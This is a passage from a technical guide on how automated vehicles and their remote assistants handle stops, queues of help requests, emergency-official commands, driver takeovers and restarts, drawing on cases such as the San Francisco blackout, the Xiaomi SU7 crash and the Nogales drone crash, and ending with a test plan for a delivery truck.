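That is far too high when waiting takes a minute and driving on may kill a child. If a second assistant independently also answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.2%. But two people looking at the same blurred image would not be judging independently, so the simpler rule is to wait until the arms fold in. A "Yes" needs no such check, because it only keeps the car where it is.

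On 10 December 2025, a month before the Austin incident, Waymo notified the US road-safety agency of a software recall to address vehicles passing school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Better recognition would help in such cases only if the software also gave some weight to its own reading when the remote assistant's differed.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark on many main roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles cross in turn, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

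Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted Waymo's chief executive himself.

Police were directing traffic by hand and the streets were jammed, so some of the 1,593 delays may have been cars waiting two minutes in the same queue as everyone else. The figure therefore doesn't show that the cars got stuck at nearly a quarter of the 7,000 dark signals. Waymo blames slow answers for only some of the delays. The 31 calls are firmer evidence of trouble, because someone had noticed a particular problem and could not solve it without the company.

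Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages. But when hundreds of cars request confirmation at dark junctions at once, the waiting cars block the streets.

### How the queue forms

A simple model called a finite-source queue shows how quickly waits grow. In this model, requests come from a fixed number of vehicles, and a vehicle that is already waiting does not send another request. The numbers below are illustrative and do not reconstruct the blackout.

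Let $N$ be the number of cars, $Z$ the minutes a car drives between receiving one answer and asking its next question, and $R$ the minutes from question to answer. Each car asks once every $Z+R$ minutes, so the fleet asks $N/(Z+R)$ questions a minute. Seventy assistants who need a minute for each answer can deal with 70 a minute. When they are all busy, the two rates must be equal:

$$\frac{N}{Z+R} = 70, \quad\text{so}\quad R = \frac{N}{70} - Z.$$

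With 1,000 cars that each drive for five minutes between questions, a car waits $R = 1000/70 - 5 \approx 9.3$ minutes for an answer. If each car asks only once an hour, the fleet sends about 16 questions a minute. Most assistants are then free, so a car waits only the minute or so that an assistant takes to answer.

| 1,000 cars | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Each asks after an hour, 70 staff | About 1 minute | 16 |
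| Each asks after 10 minutes, 70 staff | 4.3 minutes | 300 |
| Each asks after 5 minutes, 70 staff | 9.3 minutes | 650 |
| Each asks after 5 minutes, 140 staff | 2.1 minutes | 300 |

A small increase in how often cars request help can overload the staff. With 70 staff, the queue grows once cars request help more often than about every 13 minutes. A company could operate for years under the conditions in the table's first row and have no warning of those in the third. Halving the time per answer helps as much as doubling the staff, and a company can't hire and train 70 more people during a power cut.

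Waymo's assistants normally answer a question in much less than a minute. If each answer takes ten seconds, 70 assistants can answer 420 questions a minute, and 1,000 cars would overload them only if each car asked again within about two minutes of its last answer. A car in a blacked-out district may well reach a new dark signal that often. The questions may also have taken longer than usual to answer, or only some of the staff may have held the right certificate. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the number of people on duty that evening.

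The model leaves out some factors that shorten waits and others that lengthen them. Cars that resolve a problem without help leave the queue early, as most of Waymo's do on ordinary days. But stranded cars also lead to calls from passengers and police, which take up staff time when the queue is longest.

The easiest remedy is for cars to request help less often. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. One person can confirm an outage for a whole district, so a thousand cars don't each have to request confirmation. That confirmation should expire unless somebody renews it, like a shared report of a closed road. Zoox instead reduces the number of available robotaxis when its staff are stretched. In the example, 70 assistants can keep up only if fewer than about 420 cars request help every five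 minutes.

### When no answer comes

Most of the companies have a rule for what a vehicle does when it loses its connection. Nuro's vehicles come to a safe state, Motional's carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office sees such rules as an admission that the vehicles rely on remote staff. This is partly right, since a vehicle that has pulled over is no longer doing its job, but it got out of the traffic by itself, which is the most dangerous part.

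A rule for lost connections does not cover the blackout, though, because a car in a queue may have a perfect connection but no one available to respond. Aurora's requirement is better here because the truck must be able to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if a specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason".

Pulling over is not always the best response either. At a dark traffic signal, a car that waits its turn and crosses does less harm than one that looks for a parking space in a gridlocked street. The right default depends on the question, so the truck should have a default action and a deadline set before it sends the question. The deadlines below are illustrative.

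| The truck's question | Deadline | What it does without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dark signal a four-way stop? | 10 seconds | Crosses in turn if its sensors show a clear way |
| Does this bus have active stop signals? | None | Waits until the arms fold in or the bus leaves |
| Is the object ahead an empty bag? | 30 seconds | Goes round it if the next lane is clear, otherwise waits and asks again |
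| May I pass this barrier? | 2 minutes | Turns round and takes the south bridge |
| Is someone under the truck? | None | Stays put until a person at the scene has checked |

Two of the questions have no deadline because the lack of a reply is not evidence that the danger has passed. They should go to the front of the queue, ahead of any question the truck can safely resolve by itself. If assistants take questions in order of arrival, a question from a truck that may have run somebody over has to wait behind hundreds of questions from cars about traffic lights.

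An operator may also need to give its whole fleet the same instruction. During the blackout, Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves, which kept them from adding to the congestion.

### California's rules for emergency officials

Since 1 July 2026, California law has given police, firefighters and dispatchers their own ways to reach a driverless vehicle. Legislators passed the law in 2024, before the blackout, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules in April 2026. The text of the statute, as published by FindLaw, contains four main duties:

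- The company must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, with a person who knows where its vehicles are and what they are doing.
- Officials near the vehicle must be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle.
- That person must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.
- If the vehicle has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it in an emergency, and the company must train them to use it.

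The 30-second limit covers only the time until someone answers the call. An official could get through at once and still wait half an hour for the car to move if the person who answers has to join the same queue as everyone else. The emergency line therefore needs its own staff. If 31 calls arrived within an hour and each took ten minutes to resolve, they would keep more than five people constantly busy. Six people could barely keep up, and a company that wanted to answer nearly every call on time would need several more.

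Officials can also order vehicles out of an area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which specifies the area and how long vehicles must stay away. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This deadline applies only to sending the instruction. A car 1 km from the boundary in traffic moving at 15 km/h needs another four minutes to get out. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed its draft definition of these messages after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute.

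California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) nevertheless describes a stricter requirement. Vehicles inside the area must leave and others may not enter, and the department can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose vehicles violate this. The shortest way out may lead past the fire, so a company cannot safely comply by sending every vehicle that way. The message should therefore also mark the roads that emergency crews need.

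Only part of this protection applies to the delivery truck. If the truck weighs 10,001 pounds or more, the statute exempts it from the voice device and manual override duties, although the DMV may write separate rules for heavy trucks. The emergency line and geofencing duties still apply. If a support on the north bridge cracked, the city could therefore close the bridge to the truck with a geofencing message, because a sudden danger to life or property counts as an emergency. A closure planned weeks ahead probably would not count, so notice of it would have to reach the truck through the ordinary traffic feed.

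The department's rules also require remote assistants to have training and a valid driving licence, follow emergency crews' instructions, and be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its remote staff in the Philippines. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the requirements for remote staff to vehicles in regular service as well as those being tested.

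An emergency line that can move vehicles also attracts impostors. The statute requires companies to give officials the information they need to start sending geofencing messages, and the two sides can agree on codes at the same time. For phone calls, the company could ask for more proof when a false command could do more harm. It could immobilise a single car on request after checking that the car isn't on a railway crossing, but call the dispatch centre back before moving a car or clearing a district.

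### The traffic break on Interstate 280

Police sometimes control a freeway without barriers, phones or messages by running a traffic break. A patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes, and drivers are supposed to stay behind it. This opens a gap ahead in which a crew can clear debris. A Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco Bay Area on 6 November 2026.

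The danger of overtaking the patrol car is easy to underestimate because the road ahead of it is empty. Suppose the patrol car starts 3 miles before the debris and drives at 20 mph, while the vehicles ahead of it continue at 60 mph. The last of them passes the debris after three minutes and the patrol car arrives after nine, which gives the crew six minutes on the road. A car that overtakes the patrol car three minutes after the start and drives at 60 mph covers the remaining 2 miles in two minutes. It reaches the crew when they have been standing in the lanes for two minutes and expect no traffic for another four.

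The map does not show a traffic break, so a driver has to recognise it from the patrol car's behaviour. Software that classes the patrol car as a slow vehicle will look for a gap and pass it. Because the software has already classified the car, it will not request help, and the remote assistants respond only to requests.

California's emergency rules are also too slow for a car that has already passed the patrol car. The officer is busy driving, so a colleague would have to call the emergency line. Even if the company answers in 30 seconds, the car has covered half a mile before anyone has identified it. The car would reach the crew in the two minutes allowed for a geofencing message. Police could send the message before they begin the break if the debris can wait a few minutes. For anything more urgent, the car has to recognise the patrol car's signal by itself. A cautious rule would be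 never to overtake a police vehicle that is moving across lanes with its lights flashing, even if the next lane looks free.

California's freeway ban of 11 November came five days after the traffic break and also followed the construction-zone incursions described earlier. On 19 November, Waymo filed its recall over closed freeway lanes and another over manually directed traffic. Manual direction is also a problem on city streets, where the freeway ban does not apply. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at many junctions where the signals were dark, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive off while an officer is signalling it to wait.

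The DMV's April rules let it respond to such failures by restricting where, when and how fast a company's vehicles drive, and how many it may use. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, so it needed Cruise's agreement to halve the company's fleet in August 2023. A company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data on how it corrected the problem. That data should also count the traffic breaks its cars handled correctly, as it should for closed lanes.

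## Returning control to a person and restarting after a stop

After an automated vehicle stops for a police officer or requests help, someone has to decide how it should continue. If the car has a driver, they may have to take over while it is still moving, with a few seconds to understand the road ahead. If the vehicle is stationary, a remote operator may restart it while the reason for the stop is still there. Either situation can cause an accident, even if the automation handled the original problem well.

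### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are poorly placed to take over from machines. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators have to monitor the automation and step in when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

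An operator who is out of practice at controlling a process by hand overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth, while one who does it every day needs only a few small adjustments. The practised operator also has an up-to-date picture of the process, and Bainbridge noted that some operators arrived a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build one. Somebody who takes over in an emergency has to act without that picture. The operator may not even notice the emergency, because people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display where hardly anything happens.

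Automation can also hide a failure until it is severe. If a truck's software steers to compensate for a slowly deflating tyre, the truck stays in the middle of its lane until the software can steer no further, and whoever takes over then gets a vehicle that is already hard to control.

As automation improves, takeovers become rarer and harder, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most operator training. Airline pilots practise failures in simulators, but private drivers get almost no such training. Her argument shows that a designer can't treat a person who has been watching for an hour like one who has been driving for an hour, though it doesn't show that automation causes more accidents than it prevents.

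### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but it ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds in individual experiments. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were doing something else, especially if they were holding a phone or tablet.

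Drivers on real roads probably take longer than the average, because many of the participants were in simulators, expected something to happen, and faced urgent scenarios that forced them to be quick. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency ahead, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. In another meta-analysis, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) found that drivers take over less well when they have been doing something else. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) found that earlier warnings led to safer responses to a conflict ahead.

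Designers also need to know how long the slowest drivers take. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. This distribution has a long tail of slow responses, so one driver in 20 would take longer than 5.7 seconds, and about one in 360 would take longer than 10. With 100,000 takeovers a day, about 280 drivers would miss a ten-second limit.

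The earlier formula for the highest safe speed used a delay of half a second because the truck brakes by itself. If a person has to brake, the delay must include the time needed to take over. The figures below are for a closure that the sensors recognise at 100 m, with firm braking on a dry road.

| Who brakes | Delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 0.5 s | 105 km/h |
| A driver with the average takeover time | 2.7 s | 75 km/h |
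| A driver who needs ten seconds | 10 s | 33 km/h |

A driver who touches the controls has only begun to regain control of the vehicle. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Carmakers often use reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel to keep drivers ready to take over. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track with 76 drivers, who supervised a car that drove itself very well for half an hour and then failed to avoid a stationary object. The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 still crashed while looking at the object. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it, which a camera that checks where a driver is looking can't detect.

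### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the rule on automated lane keeping in cars with a driver, requires the system to warn the driver when it needs them to take over. This warning, called a "transition demand", combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started.

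The system keeps driving during those 10 seconds. A driver who takes hold of the wheel ends the demand to take over only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. The driver can also switch the system off by turning the wheel firmly enough, or by braking harder than the system while holding the wheel. These thresholds prevent accidental contact, such as a passenger's elbow bumping the wheel, from turning off the automation at 100 km/h.

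For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit where automated driving has to end, the system must issue the demand early enough that the car would stop before the exit without the driver's help. The regulation sets 4 m/s² as the target limit for braking in this manoeuvre. At a speed $v$, the demand must therefore come at least

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

metres before the event. That is about 200 m at 60 km/h and 520 m at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits.

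The regulation counts roadworks as an unplanned event, so the system issues the demand as soon as it detects them. If the system first detects a barrier from 100 m away at 130 km/h, the car reaches it in less than 3 seconds, so the driver cannot count on having 10 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to stop behind a blocked lane without help, at any speed at which it operates.

The 10 seconds are safe because the car can manage without the driver. A longer period would give slow drivers more time, so fewer cars would stop on motorways. But the system would have to predict its limits further ahead, and would probably issue more unnecessary demands.

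### The Xiaomi crash

Assisted driving at Level 2 has no such period, because the driver is supposed to be watching throughout. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway near Tongling, in eastern China, approached roadworks where barriers closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and the three students in it died. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) gives the company's log.

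| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assisted driving is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The car detects an obstacle, issues a warning and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° to the left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver turns the wheel 1° to the right and brakes at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier at 97 km/h |

China Daily reported that the crash happened one second after the takeover, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* put it at three seconds. The log is compatible with both.

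The warning came 2 to 4 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 60 to 120 m from the barrier. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², about as hard as tyres allow on a dry road, needs 97 m to stop from 116 km/h. The best possible response might have prevented the crash if the warning came 4 seconds ahead, but not if it came 2 seconds ahead. At 97 km/h, the car still had 70% of the kinetic energy it had at 116 km/h.

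The driver took over in about one second, faster than the 2.3-second average response that TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) cites from NHTSA. The stronger case against her concerns the preceding minutes. She was legally responsible for watching the road, and Fortune (2025) reported that the car had issued alerts because she apparently wasn't holding the wheel. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks before the car did.

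But the car was travelling at 116 km/h in the dark, and its automatic emergency braking was not designed to recognise the kind of obstacle ahead. According to TechNode, Xiaomi's system ignored cones and barriers, which could otherwise have triggered false braking. The design relied on the driver to make up for this after 17 minutes with little to do, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. Chinese government guidelines cited by TechNode suggest at least 10 seconds between a warning and the takeover. At 116 km/h the car would have covered 322 m in that time, so the warning would have had to come from roadworks data or from sensors with a much longer range.

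This account comes entirely from Xiaomi's own log, and no official finding on the cause is known. The published log also omits how hard the car was braking just before the driver took over. If it was braking harder than she did, her takeover reduced the braking. UN Regulation 157 guards against this in the systems it covers by letting the brake pedal override the system only if the driver's braking slows the car more than the system would.

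### Nogales: the second console

A takeover can also go wrong because the new controls are in a different position from the old ones. At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection used the 10,000-pound uncrewed aircraft to patrol the Mexican border. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes the two nearly identical consoles in the ground station, one used by the pilot to fly the aircraft and the other by a border agent to operate the camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on what the console was controlling. On whichever console was flying the aircraft, the forward position kept the fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stayed in the middle.

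When the first console froze, the pilot transferred control to the second. The checklist required him to first move the second console's lever forward to match the first, but he was in a hurry and skipped this step, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. As soon as the second console took control, its lever commanded the fuel valve to close, and the engine stopped.

An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why. He cut the radio link so that the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet and fly its stored lost-link route. The aircraft began the route, but it couldn't climb with its engine stopped, and it sank out of radio range. The second console was working, and the NTSB found that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine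 if he had recognised the problem quickly.

NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a required instructor in its finding of probable cause. It also criticised the lever's double function, with good reason. The procedure for switching positions was weak protection against an engine shutdown, since two crews got it wrong within two years. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had cut off a similar aircraft's fuel in the same way while switching positions, but had managed to restart the engine.

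After the crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. This would have prevented the shutdown, but it can also leave a pilot stuck at a frozen console while he works out which lever is wrong, so the display would at least have to show him which one it is. The comparison should also include the position of the fuel valve itself, since a frozen console may no longer send the correct lever position.

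### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers have a more general remedy called bumpless transfer. They set the new controller's output equal to the old one's at the moment of switching, then let the new controller move towards its own target.

Suppose the truck is climbing a hill at 15 m/s, and its main controller commands 40% of full drive power. A backup controller takes over with a target speed $v^*$ of 14 m/s. It calculates its command $u$ as

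$$u = K(v^* - v) + I,$$

where $v$ is the truck's speed and $K$ is 10 percentage points per m/s. The term $I$ builds up over time to correct lasting errors, such as the pull of the hill. If $I$ starts at zero, the first command is $10 \times (14 - 15) = -10\%$. The truck goes from 40% power to light braking in an instant, with traffic behind it.

For a bumpless transfer, the designer solves the equation for the starting value of $I$:

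$$I = u_{old} - K(v^* - v) = 40 - (-10) = 50.$$

The backup's first command is then $-10 + 50 = 40\%$, the same as before. If $I$ falls by 2 percentage points a second for each m/s of excess speed, the power starts to drop at that rate and the truck slows gently.

Software can set its starting value instantly, but a person's hands and a lever may start in any position. At Nogales, a designer could have made the second console keep the fuel valve open until the pilot moved the lever forward to match, and only then respond to the lever. Alternatively, a motor could move the inactive lever along with the active one so that their positions always match.

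Steering usually has to be handed over gradually. If a truck is travelling at 15 m/s through a bend with a radius of 100 m and control switches suddenly to a person whose steering wheel is straight, the truck will be more than a metre off its path after one second. UN Regulation 157 allows a car to reduce its steering support step by step after the driver takes over. It also forbids the car from switching automatically to a lesser assistance mode, so the driver doesn't have to guess which part of the steering the car is still doing.

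Bumpless transfer also preserves the old controller's errors. If the main controller was accelerating the truck towards the closed bridge, a backup that starts by copying it will accelerate too. A planned handover should still be smooth, but a backup that takes over to stop the truck should apply its own braking at once. If both controllers are braking, the truck should follow the harder braking command until the danger is over.

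### Stay, limp or rejoin

The decision to move a stopped vehicle again is less rushed than the decision to stop it, but also less well studied. Kröger and Brettin found that published work on minimal risk manoeuvres mostly doesn't cover what happens after the vehicle comes to rest. They write that the remote operator must then identify why the vehicle stopped, check its health, and decide whether it should stay, "limp" to a better place with reduced capabilities, or rejoin traffic.

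Whether the vehicle should stay or move depends on where it has stopped. In a motorway lane, Kröger and Brettin see a strong reason to move it, either back into the flow or onto the shoulder. On a motorway shoulder, staying may be safer than rejoining, even if the vehicle is working perfectly, because of the difference in speed. If a truck pulls out from standstill with acceleration $a$ while a car approaches from behind at a steady speed $v$, the truck needs a gap of at least $v^2/2a$ to reach the car's speed before the car catches up. At 1 m/s², this is about 100 m in 50 km/h street traffic and more than 310 m on a motorway at 90 km/h. In town, Kröger and Brettin consider both staying and moving less critical.

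Moving a damaged vehicle can also leave it in a worse place. It might swerve into the next lane, or the operator's connection might drop during the move. Drivers who have got used to the vehicle being stationary may not expect it to move. An operator can limit the harm from a lost connection by moving the vehicle in short steps, each ending somewhere it could stay if the connection failed.

Leaving a stopped vehicle in place has dangers too, as a crash on an expressway in Ruijin, eastern China, illustrates. On 2 October 2025, a conventional truck stalled in the left lane at about 3:41 a.m. Its driver called his fleet operator and put out four cones. At around 4 a.m., a car on assisted driving hit the truck, and all three people in the car died, according to Global Times' *Fatal expressway crash involving assisted-driving system sparks debate over driver responsibility*. The investigators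 blamed both the inattentive car driver and the truck's stop in the lane. One crash doesn't show how often this happens, but the operator of a stranded truck can't assume that approaching cars will recognise it, whether a person or software is driving them.

Kröger and Brettin point out a weakness in the health check. The operator sees the vehicle mainly through its own sensors, and a problem with those sensors may be why it stopped. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault is still present. If a test that detects 95% of such faults finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the test relies on the suspect sensor and detects only half of them, a clean result still leaves a chance of about 5%. A passing vehicle from the same fleet, a roadside camera or a technician can provide more independent evidence.

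Kröger and Brettin drew up decision trees for five of their reasons for stopping, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The trees cover private cars and consist of yes-or-no questions without probabilities, so they help an operator find options more than rank them. Many branches end with the vehicle returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, which places more responsibility on the operator. They call it paradoxical to bring back a person, now in an office, to make up for the limits of a system built to remove human error, which is the same irony Bainbridge described.

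### Legal conditions for leaving a stop

EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after a check confirms that the cause has gone. The vehicle's self-checks, an operator on board or a remote operator can confirm this, alone or together. ISO 23793-1, the international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes, so self-checks alone could satisfy the EU's wording but not the standard.

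The following comparison relies on Kröger and Brettin for the EU, German and Swiss rules, and on UNECE for the last row.

| Rules | Who clears the vehicle to leave | If it can't find its own way out |
|---|---|---|
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Self-checks, an operator, or both | The manufacturer's manual gives the procedure |
| Germany | A remote supervisor approves the vehicle's proposed manoeuvre or chooses among several | The supervisor suggests another manoeuvre if the vehicle requests one, and may have to switch the automation off |
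| Switzerland | A remote operator, in the same way | Only a driver at the scene may move it |
| UN Regulation 157, cars with a driver | The driver | The driver drives manually; the automation stays off until the next engine start |

Kröger and Brettin refer to a "remote driver present on site", which leaves some doubt about whether the Swiss rule requires the person to be at the vehicle. If so, a stranded vehicle waits longer in Switzerland than in Germany, but the Swiss rule is safer after a collision because somebody can look underneath the vehicle before it moves. The German rule suits an undamaged vehicle that only needs someone to suggest a manoeuvre, such as backing into a field entrance to turn round.

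None of these rules describes what to do about a partial failure, such as the loss of a spare power supply. Kröger and Brettin want regulators to close this gap. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's experts amended the fallback requirements of the new regulation, No. 185, shortly before the vote. A designer who worked from an earlier draft therefore needs to check those requirements again.

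### Resetting without restarting

Under EU machinery law, releasing the emergency stop button on a factory machine must not restart it. Releasing the button may only make a restart possible, and somebody then has to give a separate start command. Without this rule, a worker who pulled out the button to see whether it was stuck could start a press with a colleague's hand inside.

Clearing the truck's stop and ordering it to drive must therefore be separate actions. Suppose a loader pulls the emergency lever because a child has run behind the truck, and ten minutes later a police officer pushes the lever back to see what it does. The truck should stay stopped, with its motors off, until someone has checked around it and told it to go.

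A less obvious danger is that the stopped truck's computer may still hold a permission to pass the barrier and an unfinished command to pull out. If the truck carries these out on reset, the reset has in effect restarted it. After a reset, or when power returns after a failure, the truck should therefore discard every movement command it received earlier and plan again from its present position.

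A designer should require the separate start command after an emergency stop, a collision, or a fault that ended automated driving. Ordinary pauses in traffic can end automatically, because otherwise the truck would need human approval at each red light.

### The truck in front of the bridge

Suppose the truck has pulled into the lay-by at km 5.6 because nothing confirmed that the north bridge was open. The remote operator works through the decision as follows:

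1. **Cause.** The city confirms that the bridge is closed and will stay closed until tomorrow.
2. **Health.** The brakes, steering and sensors pass their checks. The truck has hit nothing, the cameras show nobody close to it, and it has enough charge for the 21.6 km back to the depot and over the south bridge.
3. **Choice.** The truck can stay, or turn round and rejoin traffic. It has no need to limp, because nothing is wrong with it.

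The EU's condition causes a problem at the first step. If the stop counts as a minimal risk condition and its cause is recorded as "the bridge is closed", the cause will still be there tonight and the truck will not be allowed to leave, even in the opposite direction. If the cause is recorded as "the truck has no usable route", a new route removes it. The second description is more accurate, since the closed bridge endangers the truck only while its route leads there. The designer should therefore make the truck record why it stopped in terms of what it was about to do.

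The illustrative figures from the earlier comparison of stopping places help with the third step. Waiting for an hour adds 0.3 units of expected harm in the lay-by and 6 in the lane. If turning round carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slow collision that causes 20 units of harm, it adds 0.02. Turning round is clearly better than waiting until tomorrow in either place. But the operator of a truck in the lay-by can reasonably spend ten minutes finding out whether the south bridge is open, while a truck in the lane should go to the front of the operator's queue.

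Other combinations of cause and health lead to other choices:

| Cause | Health | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic feed is silent | Sound | Stay in the lay-by for a set time, then treat the bridge as closed and go south |
| The bridge is closed, and the truck stands in the lane | One forward sensor has failed | Limp at walking pace to the nearest place off the road |
| The bridge has reopened | The brakes fail their check | Stay until a technician arrives |
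| The truck hit something on the approach | Unknown | Stay until someone has looked underneath |

In the third row, the original reason for the stop has gone but the truck still mustn't move. A system that checks only whether that reason has gone would release the truck, so the operator needs a full check of the truck's health even when the reason for the stop looks obvious.

### When both options are unacceptable

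Kröger and Brettin recognise that an operator may have to choose between leaving a vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Suppose a truck has stopped in its lane just after a bend, at night, with a steering fault that sometimes pulls it to the left. The recovery crew needs 40 minutes. The operator's company accepts at most 1 unit of expected harm from a single stop.

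Staying for 40 minutes carries 4 units of risk. Creeping to the shoulder carries 2 units, because there is a 1 in 50 chance that the truck swerves across the oncoming lane and another vehicle hits it at speed. Creeping is better, but its risk is still twice the limit.

The operator may have a third option, which is to make staying less dangerous. If a police car can block the lane within 5 minutes, the truck is exposed to traffic at the full rate only until then, which adds 0.5 units of risk. If the risk for the remaining 35 minutes falls to that of standing on the shoulder, the total is about 0.7 units, which is within the limit. The operator should therefore call the police first. A designer can prepare for this by having the system automatically send the police the truck's exact position and lane.

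If nobody can come in time, the operator has to choose the lesser harm, and Kröger and Brettin warn that this choice could raise legal problems. People can easily trace a crash during the manoeuvre to the operator who ordered it, while a crash into the stationary truck looks more like bad luck. An operator who fears blame may therefore leave the truck standing when moving it would be safer. The company can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance how to compare the two risks and by recording what the operator knew at the time.

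Kröger and Brettin also question whether a vehicle should carry out a manoeuvre that ends in such a position. It might instead drive a little further and stop in a better place, although this takes longer and may be impossible with a serious fault. Their other suggestion is the rule described earlier, to drive only where an acceptable stop exists. Under that rule, the truck's permitted network would exclude the bend until the road has a lay-by there or the truck has backup steering that can get it past the bend.

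## Testing the stop, the detour and the override

After deciding how the truck should stop, reroute, obey commands and restart, the designer still has to show that it does so when the bridge is closed. Ordinary driving provides little evidence of this. Before a company may deploy a heavy automated truck in California, it must complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, according to the California DMV. If a truck meets an unmapped closure once every 50,000 miles, each phase includes only about ten. The designer therefore has to stage closures.

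### Seven tests for the truck

The pass criteria below use the illustrative limits and deadlines from earlier sections. The team should write down its own criteria before the first run, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Test | Set-up | The truck passes if | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure absent from the map | A crew puts a barrier across the north bridge while the city's feed still lists it as open | It stops short of the barrier, reports the closure and starts the detour within 2 minutes | It squeezes past the barrier, or it stops correctly and stays there because the route planner never receives the report |
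| Sign that contradicts the map | A "Bridge closed" sign stands by the road; in half the runs it refers to a different bridge | It stops for the sign that applies to its route and drives past the other | It ignores both signs or stops for both |
| Link loss during the detour | Testers cut the radio at a random point on the way south | It keeps to the detour, and stops in a lay-by if its evidence that the south bridge is open has expired | The planner reloads the stored route and sends the truck back north |
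| No reply from remote staff | Assistants leave a question unanswered | It takes the default action for that question by the deadline | It waits indefinitely, or treats silence as permission |
| Wrong reply | An assistant answers "No" when the truck asks whether a school bus has active stop signals, although it has | It waits until the bus's stop arms fold in | It drives past the bus |
| Mistaken override | An assistant orders it past the barrier with a code for another bridge; in other runs the code is right, but a slab is missing beyond the barrier | It refuses the wrong code, and with the right one it stops before the gap | It accepts any valid code, or returns to normal speed before it has measured the road |
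| Many vehicles stopping at once | A simulator cuts the feed to 100 trucks while staff work at real consoles | No truck stops on a bridge or railway crossing, and somebody answers the emergency line within 30 seconds | The trucks all choose the same lay-by and queue back into the traffic lane |

A truck that never crossed a bridge would do well in several of these tests. Testers should therefore mix in runs with open bridges, correct answers and valid commands, without telling the remote staff which kind each run is.

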